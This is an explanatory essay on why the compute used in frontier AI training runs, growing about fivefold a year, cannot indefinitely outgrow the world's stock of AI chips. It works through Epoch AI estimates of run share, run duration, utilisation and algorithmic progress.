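# Why frontier AI training runs cannot keep outgrowing the world's stock of AI compute

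## Training compute, the compute stock and how fast each has grown

Large AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, acquire their abilities in training. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model. Frontier runs, the largest of their time, use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

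Developers have made training runs bigger because bigger runs have, so far, produced better models. Since 2020, the computation used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, while the combined computing power of the world's AI chips has recently grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year. Every run has to use chips that exist, so training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. How soon its growth must slow depends on the two rates, both of which are less certain than these round numbers suggest.

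Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that keeps a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems and another of AI chip sales. Using one institute's numbers keeps the definitions roughly consistent. But when two of the figures below agree, that is only weak evidence that they are right, because they often rest on the same data.

### The units

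Computers train models by adding and multiplying numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a run's training compute is the total number of FLOP in it. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Multiplying that speed by the number of seconds the chip works gives the total FLOP it has performed.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, rates its H100 chip at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in an 8-bit number format. The largest training run with a public compute estimate took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 working at its full rated speed would need roughly 8,000 years to do that much computation. No chip reaches its full rated speed in a real run, and the fraction it does reach is called its utilisation.

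The world's AI chips come in dozens of models with very different computing power, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them all to H100-equivalents, or H100e. It divides each model's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips of that model. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e, its newer B200 as about 2.5, and the H20, a version that Nvidia weakened for sale in China, as only 0.15.

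H100e compares chips by their rated arithmetic speed, but two chips with the same rating can differ in memory, networking and how well software uses them. These differences can matter a lot for inference, which means running a trained model, because inference is often limited more by memory than by arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. Training depends more on arithmetic, so H100e is a better guide to training capacity, though still a rough one.

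A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A quantity growing 5x a year doubles every 5.2 months, and one growing 2.5x a year doubles every nine months. If the two started equal, after three years the first would have grown 125 times and the second almost 16 times, so the first would be eight times as large. Some sources give these rates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that 5x a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude and 2.5x is 0.4.

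### The growth of training compute

The 5x figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026. It describes frontier language models since 2020, over which time the trend rose by a factor of about 10,000. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year. Over five years, 4x annual growth compounds to about 1,000x, and 6x to nearly 8,000x.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* identifies frontier models by taking Epoch's list of notable models, keeping those that handle language, and then keeping only models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released. Including every language model would let the many small ones skew the trend, while including only record-setting models would leave just a handful of data points. Part of the resulting 5x annual growth in training compute comes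 from longer runs, so the number of chips used in each run has grown by less than 5x a year.

In an earlier analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI measured the trend several ways and recommended "4-5x" a year as a summary. Training compute for notable models of all kinds had grown 4.1x a year since 2010 (Epoch AI later updated this to 4.4x). For models in the running top ten, the rate was 5.3x over the whole period, but it had slowed to about 4.2x around 2018. Training compute for language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. After they caught up around the middle of 2020, the rate for the top ten language models fell to about 5x (interval 3.1x to 7.3x).

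These results depend on which models are included. The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent rate for the top ten to 3.3x. A trend that starts in 2020 and covers only language models avoids both this problem and the catching-up years, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

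Epoch AI also checked the trend against models whose training compute it had already estimated. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from that point predicts that the largest model in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, would take 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of 5x predicts 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, the two rates predict 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵, closer to the prediction from the slower rate.

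The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,700 times the compute used to train GPT-3 a little over five years earlier, or growth of 4.3x a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the 5x estimate draws on many more. But the record has grown at a rate near the bottom of that estimate's interval, which is a reason not to treat 5x as exact.

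After Grok 4 the record goes quiet. The companies with the strongest models keep them closed and seldom disclose how much computation went into them, and in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) the institute acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Its summary of findings still places Grok 4 first, with no 2026 model above it. (The summary may be somewhat stale: the largest data centre it lists has less than half the computing power of the largest on the November dashboard.)

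The 5x trend is measured up to about early 2025 and mostly extrapolated since then. Extending it from Grok 4 implies a largest run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁷ across the 90% interval. No public estimate shows whether any run has reached that size. The nearest thing to indirect evidence is the growth of OpenAI's total computing power, around 4x a year through 2025, which Epoch AI points out roughly matches the training trend. But a company's total also covers experiments and inference, and the share that goes to its largest run can change from year to year.

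### Counting the world's AI chips

The compute stock is the combined computing power of all the AI chips installed in the world. No register of these chips exists, and most chip designers do not publish how many they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from financial data.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold in three steps. It starts with the AI computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, which totaled $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next fiscal year, and $111.0 billion in the first nine months of the one after. Epoch AI then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. Finally, it divides each model's revenue by an estimated price per chip, which for the H100 and the closely related H200 ranges from $22,000 to $35,000, depending on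 the year.

Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on this result. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the H100's generation, and 3 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low. Since a Blackwell chip counts for roughly 2.5 H100e, the model misses a little over a million H100e of Blackwells, and its surplus of Hoppers offsets about a quarter of that. The remaining error is tolerable against a stock of 15 to 20 million H100e.

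Other chip designers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings, and the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies on one disclosure from the company and what is known about its large data centres. For Huawei's chips, it relies on outside analysts. It is least confident in the Amazon numbers. For most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

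The count omits some small designers and, for most of the others, sales before 2024. It also does not subtract retired chips. Neither omission matters much while sales grow this fast. The quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in early 2026 add up to about 1.6 million H100e for all the chips in the table sold before 2024. If owners had scrapped all of them, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% smaller.

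### Chips sold and chips operating

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which accompanied the first release of Epoch's sales data, reported "more than 15 million", but its figures for the last months of 2025 were incomplete. Not all of the chips sold were running, because a chip that has left the factory may still have to be installed in a server, travel to a data centre, and wait there for power, cooling and network cables.

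The institute estimates how many chips were operating from cumulative sales at an earlier date. If installation takes three months, the chips in use at the end of December are those that designers had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes six months, they are those sold by the end of June, about 12 million. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late in the year, which favours the higher estimate. But Nvidia sells many chips to server makers and may book the revenue well before a data centre receives them, which favours the lower one.

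Counting chips sold or chips operating changes a run's or company's share of the stock but makes almost no difference to growth rates. A million H100e is 5% of the chips sold but 8% of the low estimate of chips operating. If the delay between sale and operation is steady, operating chips grow by the same factor as chips sold. The growth rates would differ only if the delay changed, for instance if new chips began to pile up in warehouses because there wasn't enough electricity to run them.

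### Why the published growth rates disagree

Epoch AI has published growth rates for AI computing power of 2.3x, 2.5x, 3.3x and several other figures. Much of the difference arises because some describe the stock while others describe additions, meaning the computing power of the chips that designers sell in a given period.

The lowest figure, 2.3x a year, is for the stock of Nvidia chips alone. It leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and others, which together make up more than a third of the total. Epoch AI compared it with growth of 2.4x a year in the computing power that frontier runs use. The missing chips can't fully explain why the figure is so low, because Nvidia's own quarterly sales, measured in H100e, grew by about 2.9x a year between spring 2022 and autumn 2025, according to Epoch's later sales table. The 2.3x figure probably covers a longer period that includes slower years.

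The 3.3x figure covers all the major designers since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. It is the growth rate of additions to the stock, because it comes from a trend line through the computing power sold in each quarter, although Epoch AI presents it as growth in total available computing capacity. In the underlying table, quarterly sales rose from about 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, a 55-fold rise in three and a quarter years, or 3.4x a year. That calculation is crude, because the earliest quarters contain only Nvidia's chips, but the result is close to 3.3x.

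An exceptional 2023 also raised the 3.3x rate considerably. Companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT appeared, and additions grew roughly 6x that year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026) starts its trend in 2024 instead and finds that quarterly additions grew about 2.5x a year. This estimate is the most recent and the most useful for looking ahead, because it describes the market after the rush.

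The growth estimate could still be somewhat off in either direction. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that there are signs growth slowed further within the period, but that the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull between two generations of chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had begun to ship Rubin, its next generation, but had recognised no sales from it up to the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from one quarter to the next in 2026. A few strong quarters could raise the estimate again.

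Annual comparisons are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that the world added 2.7 times as much AI compute in 2025 as in 2024, and that the stock tripled over the year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a higher growth rate for the world's computing capacity, 3.4x a year. That figure dates from May, before the newer estimate for additions, and now looks high for projections starting at the end of 2026.

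### From additions to the stock

The stock tripled in a year, although additions to it grew only 2.7x and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The surge of 2023 and 2024 added a very large number of chips compared with the few that existed before, so the stock grew faster than its additions for a while. As the stock gets bigger, that effect wears off and its growth rate falls towards that of additions.

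The following calculation is an illustration based on the estimates above, not a published forecast. It assumes that the stock tripled during 2025 to reach 20 million H100e at the end of the year, so it began the year at 6.7 million and grew by 13.3 million. It also assumes that annual additions grow 2.5x every year from then on, and it ignores retirements.

| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Stock at year's end (million H100e) | Growth factor of the stock |
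|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.0x |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 83.3 | 136.7 | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 208.3 | 345.0 | 2.5x |

The general rule behind the table is short. Call the stock's growth factor this year G and the growth factor of additions *a*. The part of today's stock that arrived this year is 1 − 1/G, which for a tripling is two-thirds. Next year's additions are *a* times as large, so next year's growth factor is

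1 + *a* × (1 − 1/G).

With G at 3 and *a* at 2.5, the formula gives 2.67, the figure for 2026 before rounding. If G equals *a*, the formula returns *a*, so growth stays at that rate. If G starts near *a*, the gap between them shrinks each year to about 1/*a* of its previous size, here 40%, and G converges on *a* in two or three years.

The result therefore depends little on the starting point, which helps because the count of chips is very uncertain. If the stock had grown 3.5x in 2025 instead of tripling, it would grow 2.8x in 2026 and still 2.6x in 2027. The growth of annual additions matters far more. If additions kept growing 2.7x a year, as they did in 2025, the stock would grow 2.8x in 2026 and then settle at 2.7x a year. If additions grew only 2x a year, the stock would grow 2.3x in 2026 and 2.1x in 2027. If additions didn't grow and designers sold 13.3 million H100e every year, the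 stock would still grow by two-thirds in 2026 and by 40% in 2027.

Li reported in November 2026 that 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6x in a year, very close to the 2.7x in the table. That year is not calendar 2026, and the figure draws on the same chip sales data, so it confirms the arithmetic more than the inputs. If additions keep to their recent pace, 2.5x to 2.7x a year is a reasonable range for the growth of the stock over the next few years.

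## The argument that a run's share of the stock cannot rise forever

Training compute can grow 5x a year while the stock grows 2.5x because even the largest run uses only a small part of the world's AI chips, so each new run can take a larger share than the last. Arithmetic mostly determines how long this can continue.

### Four factors

The number of operations in a run depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are, how long they work and how much of their rated speed they achieve. Expressing the run's chips as a fraction of the world's stock gives an identity:

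training compute = compute stock × run share × duration × utilisation

Here the stock is measured in FLOP/s and duration in seconds. The run share is the fraction of the stock that the run occupies, averaged over the run's duration because the stock grows during that time. Suppose the stock is 10 million H100e, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. A run that occupies 1% of it for 100 days at 30% utilisation performs about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the training compute of Grok 4.

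The identity holds every year, so dividing next year's version by this year's gives a relation between growth factors:

growth of training compute = growth of stock × growth of run share × growth of duration × growth of utilisation

If runs stop getting longer and utilisation stays the same, the last two factors equal one. If training compute then grows 5x a year while the stock grows 2.5x, the largest run's share of the stock must grow by 5/2.5, or 2x a year. If the stock grows 3x a year, the share must still grow about 1.7x.

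Past growth came partly from these factors too. Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3. From early 2020 to the end of 2024, roughly the period between the two runs, the combined power of Nvidia's chips grew almost 60-fold, according to Epoch AI. Run share, duration and utilisation together must therefore have grown about 29-fold, or close to 2x a year. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs lengthened by about 1.4x a year, or a little over fivefold in five years, which leaves roughly another fivefold for run share and utilisation. This estimate is crude because it relies on two models and one company's chips, but a regression on 19 frontier models gives a similar answer. It finds that the speed runs achieved grew 3.2x a year (90% interval 2.3x to 4.3x), against 2.3x for the Nvidia stock.

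It is less clear how much of the difference came from a rise in a run's share of the stock. The same analysis gives growth of 2.4x a year for the computing power of frontier runs. If that figure refers to the chips' rated speed, the share barely rose and better utilisation accounts for most of the difference.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A run's training compute equals the stock multiplied by run share, duration and utilisation.
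2. The run share cannot exceed one.
3. Duration and utilisation also have upper limits.
4. The stock grows more slowly than training compute has been growing.

Training compute therefore cannot keep growing at its present rate indefinitely. Once run share, duration and utilisation have all reached their limits, it can grow only as fast as the stock. Epoch AI has likewise written that the computing power of frontier runs can grow faster than the world total only if those runs take a larger fraction of it.

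The identity is true by definition, so it holds regardless of engineering advances. Developers can, for example, spread a run over several data centres, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. The run can then use more chips than any one site holds, but all of them are still part of the world's stock.

A training run cannot use more than 100% of the world's AI compute. The practical limit must be lower, because other companies have chips too and a developer needs some of its own for inference. Utilisation cannot exceed 100% either. A run's duration has no logical maximum, but a run that takes years risks finishing behind one that started later with better chips and algorithms, so Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely.

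The remaining premise, the growth of the stock, is the most open to doubt because it describes what chipmakers have done lately, and they could speed up. Evidence from outside Epoch AI supports this premise for now. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's near future published in April 2025, projected that the stock would grow 2.25x a year through 2027, based on a 1.35x annual improvement in chips multiplied by a 1.65x annual increase in production. That would take the stock from 10 million H100e to about 100 million, somewhat below the 137 million that Epoch AI's more recent estimates imply.

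There is a similar but narrower gap in electricity use. The power that frontier runs draw has grown 2.1x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025. Projected growth for all AI data centres together ranges from 1.5x to 2x a year.

### A limit on growth, not on size

A run that has reached the share ceiling can still double in size whenever the stock doubles, so the ceiling does not imply a largest possible training run. The table below shows a run's share starting at 2.5% and doubling every year until it reaches 20%. The 20% ceiling is only an illustration, and duration and utilisation stay fixed.

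| Year | Stock (year 0 = 1) | Run share | Training compute (year 0 = 1) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 1 | |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5% | 5 | 5x |
| 2 | 6.3 | 10% | 25 | 5x |
| 3 | 15.6 | 20% | 125 | 5x |
| 4 | 39 | 20% | 313 | 2.5x |
| 5 | 98 | 20% | 781 | 2.5x |

In the fifth year the largest run is still 781 times its original size. Without the ceiling it would have been 3,125 times its original size, so two years of slower growth have made it smaller by a factor of four. That factor then doubles every year.

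Epoch AI makes the same distinction when it says that a slowdown in compute would not be a "wall" for AI progress. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending on chips, the stock would keep growing for years, and developers could still train new models on the chips they had. The argument rules out only the large growth factors of recent years continuing in the long run.

### How large the run share is now

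A frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it is operating, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's 2025 report. This fits Epoch's older count of Nvidia chips, which had a combined speed of about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, equal to about 4 million H100s at their 16-bit speed. A run on 100,000 H100s would use 2.5% of that capacity, and xAI's Colossus 1 data centre held the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024.

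Grok 4 offers a way to check this. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train it, meaning the work of one H100 for 246 million hours or of 246 million H100s for one hour. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by that time gives about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. Measured against the H100's exact 8-bit rating of 1,979 teraFLOP per second, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, that is a utilisation of about 29%. (If xAI trained in a 16-bit format, the proper yardstick is half as high and utilisation comes to 57%.)

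The number of chips then depends on how long the run lasted. The next table shows the number for four durations and compares each with two estimates of the stock at the end of 2024. The older estimate, 4 million H100e, covers only Nvidia chips. The newer one, 6.7 million H100e, is implied by a later count of all the major designers' chips.

| Assumed duration | Chips needed | Share of 4 million H100e | Share of 6.7 million H100e |
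|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 168,000 | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 months | 112,000 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 4 months | 84,000 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 6 months | 56,000 | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The size of the data centre helps narrow down the length of the run. Colossus 1 had grown to 200,000 H100e by February 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Grok 4 came out that July. A two-month run would have needed more than the original 100,000 chips, so it would have fitted only after the expansion. A six-month run would have used only a little over half of those chips, which seems unlikely for a company's flagship model. A run of two to four months is plausible, and would have used 1.3% to 2.5% of the stock on the later estimate. With AI 2027's figure of 10 million H100e for the stock, a three-month run's share would be 1.1%.

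The 2.5% estimate therefore looks reasonable but perhaps a little high. The check is not very independent, because Epoch AI based both its FLOP and H100-hour estimates mainly on xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague.

Grok 4's share of the stock at the end of 2025 would be smaller still, at 0.7% of the roughly 16 million H100e then in operation, but that stock includes chips that arrived after the run, which took place in the first half of the year. It is fairer to compare a later stock with a later run. The 5x trend implies a run in December 2026 about ten times the size of Grok 4, which would need 1.1 million H100e for three months at the same utilisation. That is 2.1% of the 53 million H100e that designers will have sold by the end of that year on the earlier projection, or about 2.6% if the last quarter's chips are not yet running. It would fit inside the largest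 known data centre, Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100e.

### How long the share can keep rising

If training compute grows 5x a year and the stock 2.5x, the run share after *t* years is today's share multiplied by (5/2.5) to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the share ceiling and solving for *t* gives the time left:

*t* = ln(share ceiling / present share) / ln(training growth / stock growth)

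The share has to grow eightfold to go from 2.5% to the illustrative ceiling of 20%, which takes three doublings, or three years. Even if a single run used every AI chip in the world, the share could grow only 40-fold. That would take 5.3 years, or 7.2 years if the stock grew 3x a year.

These times are short because the share grows exponentially. Going from 2.5% to 5% takes a year, and so does going from 40% to 80%, although the second increase is 16 times as large in percentage points. Doubling the ceiling therefore allows only one more doubling of the share. The added delay depends on the two growth rates, not on the original ceiling.

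| Growth of training compute | Delay from doubling the ceiling, stock growing 2.5x | Delay from doubling the ceiling, stock growing 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 5x | 1.0 year | 1.4 years |
| 6x | 0.8 years | 1.0 year |

The same delays apply to any other factor of two. If the present run share is 1.25% instead of 2.5%, the limit is one doubling further away. A one-time doubling of duration or utilisation has the same effect, because it doubles training compute once without raising the run share.

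The uncertainty about growth rates therefore matters more than the uncertainty about the present share. If training compute grows 4x a year and the stock grows 3x, a 40-fold rise in the share would take almost 13 years. At 6x and 2.5x, it would take a little over four. The formula divides by the logarithm of the ratio of the two growth rates, so when the rates are close together, a small change in either one can change the answer by years.

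Epoch AI has applied the same arithmetic to companies. In its example, two developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five.

The formula assumes that the share rises at full speed until it hits the ceiling. In practice, the share would gradually become harder to raise. Long-term contracts already tie up many of the chips that frontier developers don't use, and outbidding the current users is expensive. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause. The growth of training compute may therefore start to slow earlier, and slow more gradually, than the formula implies.

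### Is the share the right thing to measure?

One objection is that a developer's share of the world's chips does not affect how large its training runs can be. A developer sizes a training system based on the money it can raise and the price of chips. World sales depend on what everyone else is buying, much of it for inference. On this view, the developer's share is a ratio of two largely unrelated numbers, unless the developer is buying most of the world's chips.

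This objection is largely right when the share is small. Suppose a run uses 2% of the stock, and the next run uses five times as many chips while everyone else uses 2.5 times as many. The stock has to grow 2.55x instead of 2.5x, a difference chipmakers would barely notice. But if the run already uses 40%, the stock has to grow 3.5x, so either chipmakers speed up a great deal or other users get fewer chips than they wanted. The growth of the run and the growth of the stock become more closely connected as the share rises. A share that doubles every year does not stay small, so the argument predicts the large shares that the objection treats as an exception.

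Some companies also use a substantial share of the stock already. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. That was about 11% of the 16 million probably in operation. Five leading developers together used about 6.1 million, or 38%.

Doing the calculation in money gives almost the same result. Training compute equals the cost of a run multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys. Epoch AI reports that training costs have been growing 3.5x a year and that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x a year, close to the measured growth of training compute. If additions to the stock grow 2.5x a year and chips improve at the same 1.49x, the world's spending on AI chips grows about 1.7x a year. The cost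 of the largest run then roughly doubles each year relative to that spending. These trends cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck, but measuring in dollars instead of chips does not remove the problem.

The objection is right that a developer may run out of money long before it runs out of chips to buy. If spending on the largest run stopped growing, the run's training compute would grow only as fast as compute per dollar, which has recently risen about 1.5x a year. That would be a sharper slowdown than a share ceiling would cause.

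### Is 2.5% too small to matter?

Epoch AI mentioned the 2.5% figure to reassure readers. It acknowledged in a footnote that training compute was growing faster than the stock, but said this had room to continue because the share was so small. It projected that training compute would grow 4x to 5x a year until 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025.

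A run's share of the stock has room to grow, but on the report's own figures it could use up much of that room within five years. Epoch AI assumed that the stock would grow 2.3x a year, or 64x over five years. A 1,000-fold increase in training compute would then need the other three factors to grow almost 16-fold. The report expected more growth from additional chips than from longer runs. If the run share had to supply the whole 16-fold increase, it would rise from 2.5% to 39% of the world's AI computing power. If training compute instead grew 5x a year for the full five years, the share would have to reach 121% on the same assumption, which is impossible.

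The required share could be lower for two reasons. First, the report also gives a round figure of 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest runs of 2030, which is only about 200 times Grok 4 and would need a share of about 8%. Second, the stock has lately grown faster than 2.3x a year. At 2.5x a year, it would grow 98x in five years, and the 1,000-fold increase would need a share of 26%. Even so, a single run with that 26% share would use roughly as much of the world's AI compute, proportionally, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used for all purposes at the end of 2025.

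## Longer runs and better use of chips as temporary sources of growth

A developer can get more training compute from the same chips by running them for longer or closer to their rated speed. Both methods have helped training compute grow faster than the world's stock of AI compute, but there is a limit to how much more either can add.

### How much growth came from longer runs

Epoch AI estimates that training time grew 1.4x a year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x) across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. It also says that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute, but 1.4x is too slow for that. Growth factors multiply, so their contributions are proportional to their logarithms. With training compute growing 5x a year, longer runs account for only 21% of the growth (ln 1.4 / ln 5).

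The one-third figure for longer runs fits older data, but a fifth is the better estimate for the years since 2020. In a breakdown of growth in training compute since 2018, Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.53x a year, the number of chips in a run 1.69x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. At those rates, longer runs supplied a third of the growth, additional chips about 40% and faster chips the rest.

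Even that may overstate what longer runs contribute now. The table gives training times from a list that Epoch AI compiled.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
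| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

The largest runs went from two weeks to three months between 2020 and 2023, then stopped getting longer. Had they followed the 1.4x trend from GPT-4 onwards, Grok 3 would have trained for about six months. A few models trained for longer, such as Falcon-180B at 180 days, but with only about 1% of Grok 3's compute. There is little evidence on more recent runs. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), writes in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders usually estimate the largest runs at three to four months.

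Training Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as training GPT-4 and took slightly less time, so all of the growth came from more chips, faster chips and better use of them. Together, these raised the rate of computation about 4.4x a year between the two models.

### How fast the hardware behind a run has grown

Published estimates of this growth over longer periods are lower, at 2.4x, 3.2x and 3.4x a year. The 2.4x figure is for the rated speed of a run's hardware, and it matches the product of Epoch AI's trends in chip numbers and chip speed since 2018.

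The other two describe the speed runs achieved. Epoch AI got 3.2x by dividing each model's training compute by its duration. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) did much the same for the largest runs between 2019 and 2025 and found 3.4x. It assumed every run achieved 40% of its hardware's rated speed, but a constant percentage doesn't affect a growth rate.

The 2.4x and 3.4x figures differ for several reasons. In the data that start in 2018, training compute grew 4.2x a year, compared with 4.8x since 2020, and longer runs contributed a larger share of that slower growth. The three trends in the older breakdown also multiply to only about 3.6x, less than the 4.2x they should explain. Epoch AI attributes this shortfall to models with missing data, but rising utilisation, which the breakdown leaves out, could also explain some of it.

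The same breakdown shows utilisation rising about 1.1x a year. If the achieved speed of training runs grew 3.2x to 3.4x a year, the combined rated speed of their chips must have grown about 3x. The stock of Nvidia chips grew more slowly, at 2.3x a year, so the largest run's share of the world's chips probably rose, by perhaps 1.3x a year.

### The longest run worth starting

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated when starting a training run earlier stops being worthwhile. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a fixed date. Starting later leaves less time for training, but the same money buys faster chips, and better algorithms make each operation count for more.

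Let *g* be the combined annual rate at which chips and algorithms improve. A run of length *L* has to start *L* years before the deadline, so its chips and methods are worse than the deadline's best by a factor of e^(−*gL*). The useful computation it performs is therefore proportional to

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

The derivative of this expression is e^(−*gL*) × (1 − *gL*), which equals zero when *L* = 1/*g*. For a shorter run, starting a day earlier gains more than it loses, and for a longer one it loses more than it gains. Since *g* is the sum of the logarithms of the two growth factors,

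longest worthwhile run = 1 / (ln(algorithmic growth) + ln(growth of hardware price-performance))

Epoch AI assumes that price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, grows 1.35x a year and that algorithms improve 3x a year, meaning that the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 0.300 and 1.099. The longest worthwhile run is the reciprocal of their sum, 1/1.399 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

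The next table uses the same two growth rates to show how much a developer loses by choosing another length.

| Length of run | Useful computation, compared with an 8.6-month run |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A six-month run does only 6% less useful work than an 8.6-month run, so even a modest benefit from an earlier release would justify stopping at six months. A year-long run also does only 6% less, so 8.6 months is not a hard limit. But a two-year run would do less than half as much useful work as one that started 15 months later and ended at the same time.

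### When runs might reach the limit

If runs keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, Epoch AI expects them to reach the longest worthwhile duration in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

An alternative analysis by Epoch AI assumes that runs lengthen until they last one year and then abruptly stop getting longer. It compares the trend in actual training compute, which grew 4.8x a year, with the trend in the compute that the same hardware could have supplied in a full year, which grew 3.2x a year. The two trends meet in March 2029. Epoch AI gives two 90% intervals for this date, one from February 2028 to November 2030 and the other from 2026 to 2036. The wider interval is easier to believe because only 19 models had the data needed to estimate the 3.2x trend. With a cap of three years instead of one, the trends meet in 2031.

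About a year of the gap between May 2027 and March 2029 comes from the longer cap, since run lengths growing 1.4x a year take a year to go from 8.6 to 12 months. The rest comes from differences in how the two analyses fit past data. Frontier runs in December 2026 should last about seven and a half months if the May 2027 date is right, but almost five months if the March 2029 date is right.

If the largest runs take three to four months, both dates are probably too early. Longer runs would then have added almost nothing to growth since 2023, though developers could still make runs two or three times as long before reaching 8.6 months.

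### How fast algorithms improve

The calculation depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. That rate, 2.8x a year, gives a maximum run length of 9.0 months. The 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives maximum lengths of 6.1 to 13.4 months.

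Some other estimates are higher and some are lower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. If it falls tenfold a year, no run should last longer than 4.6 months.

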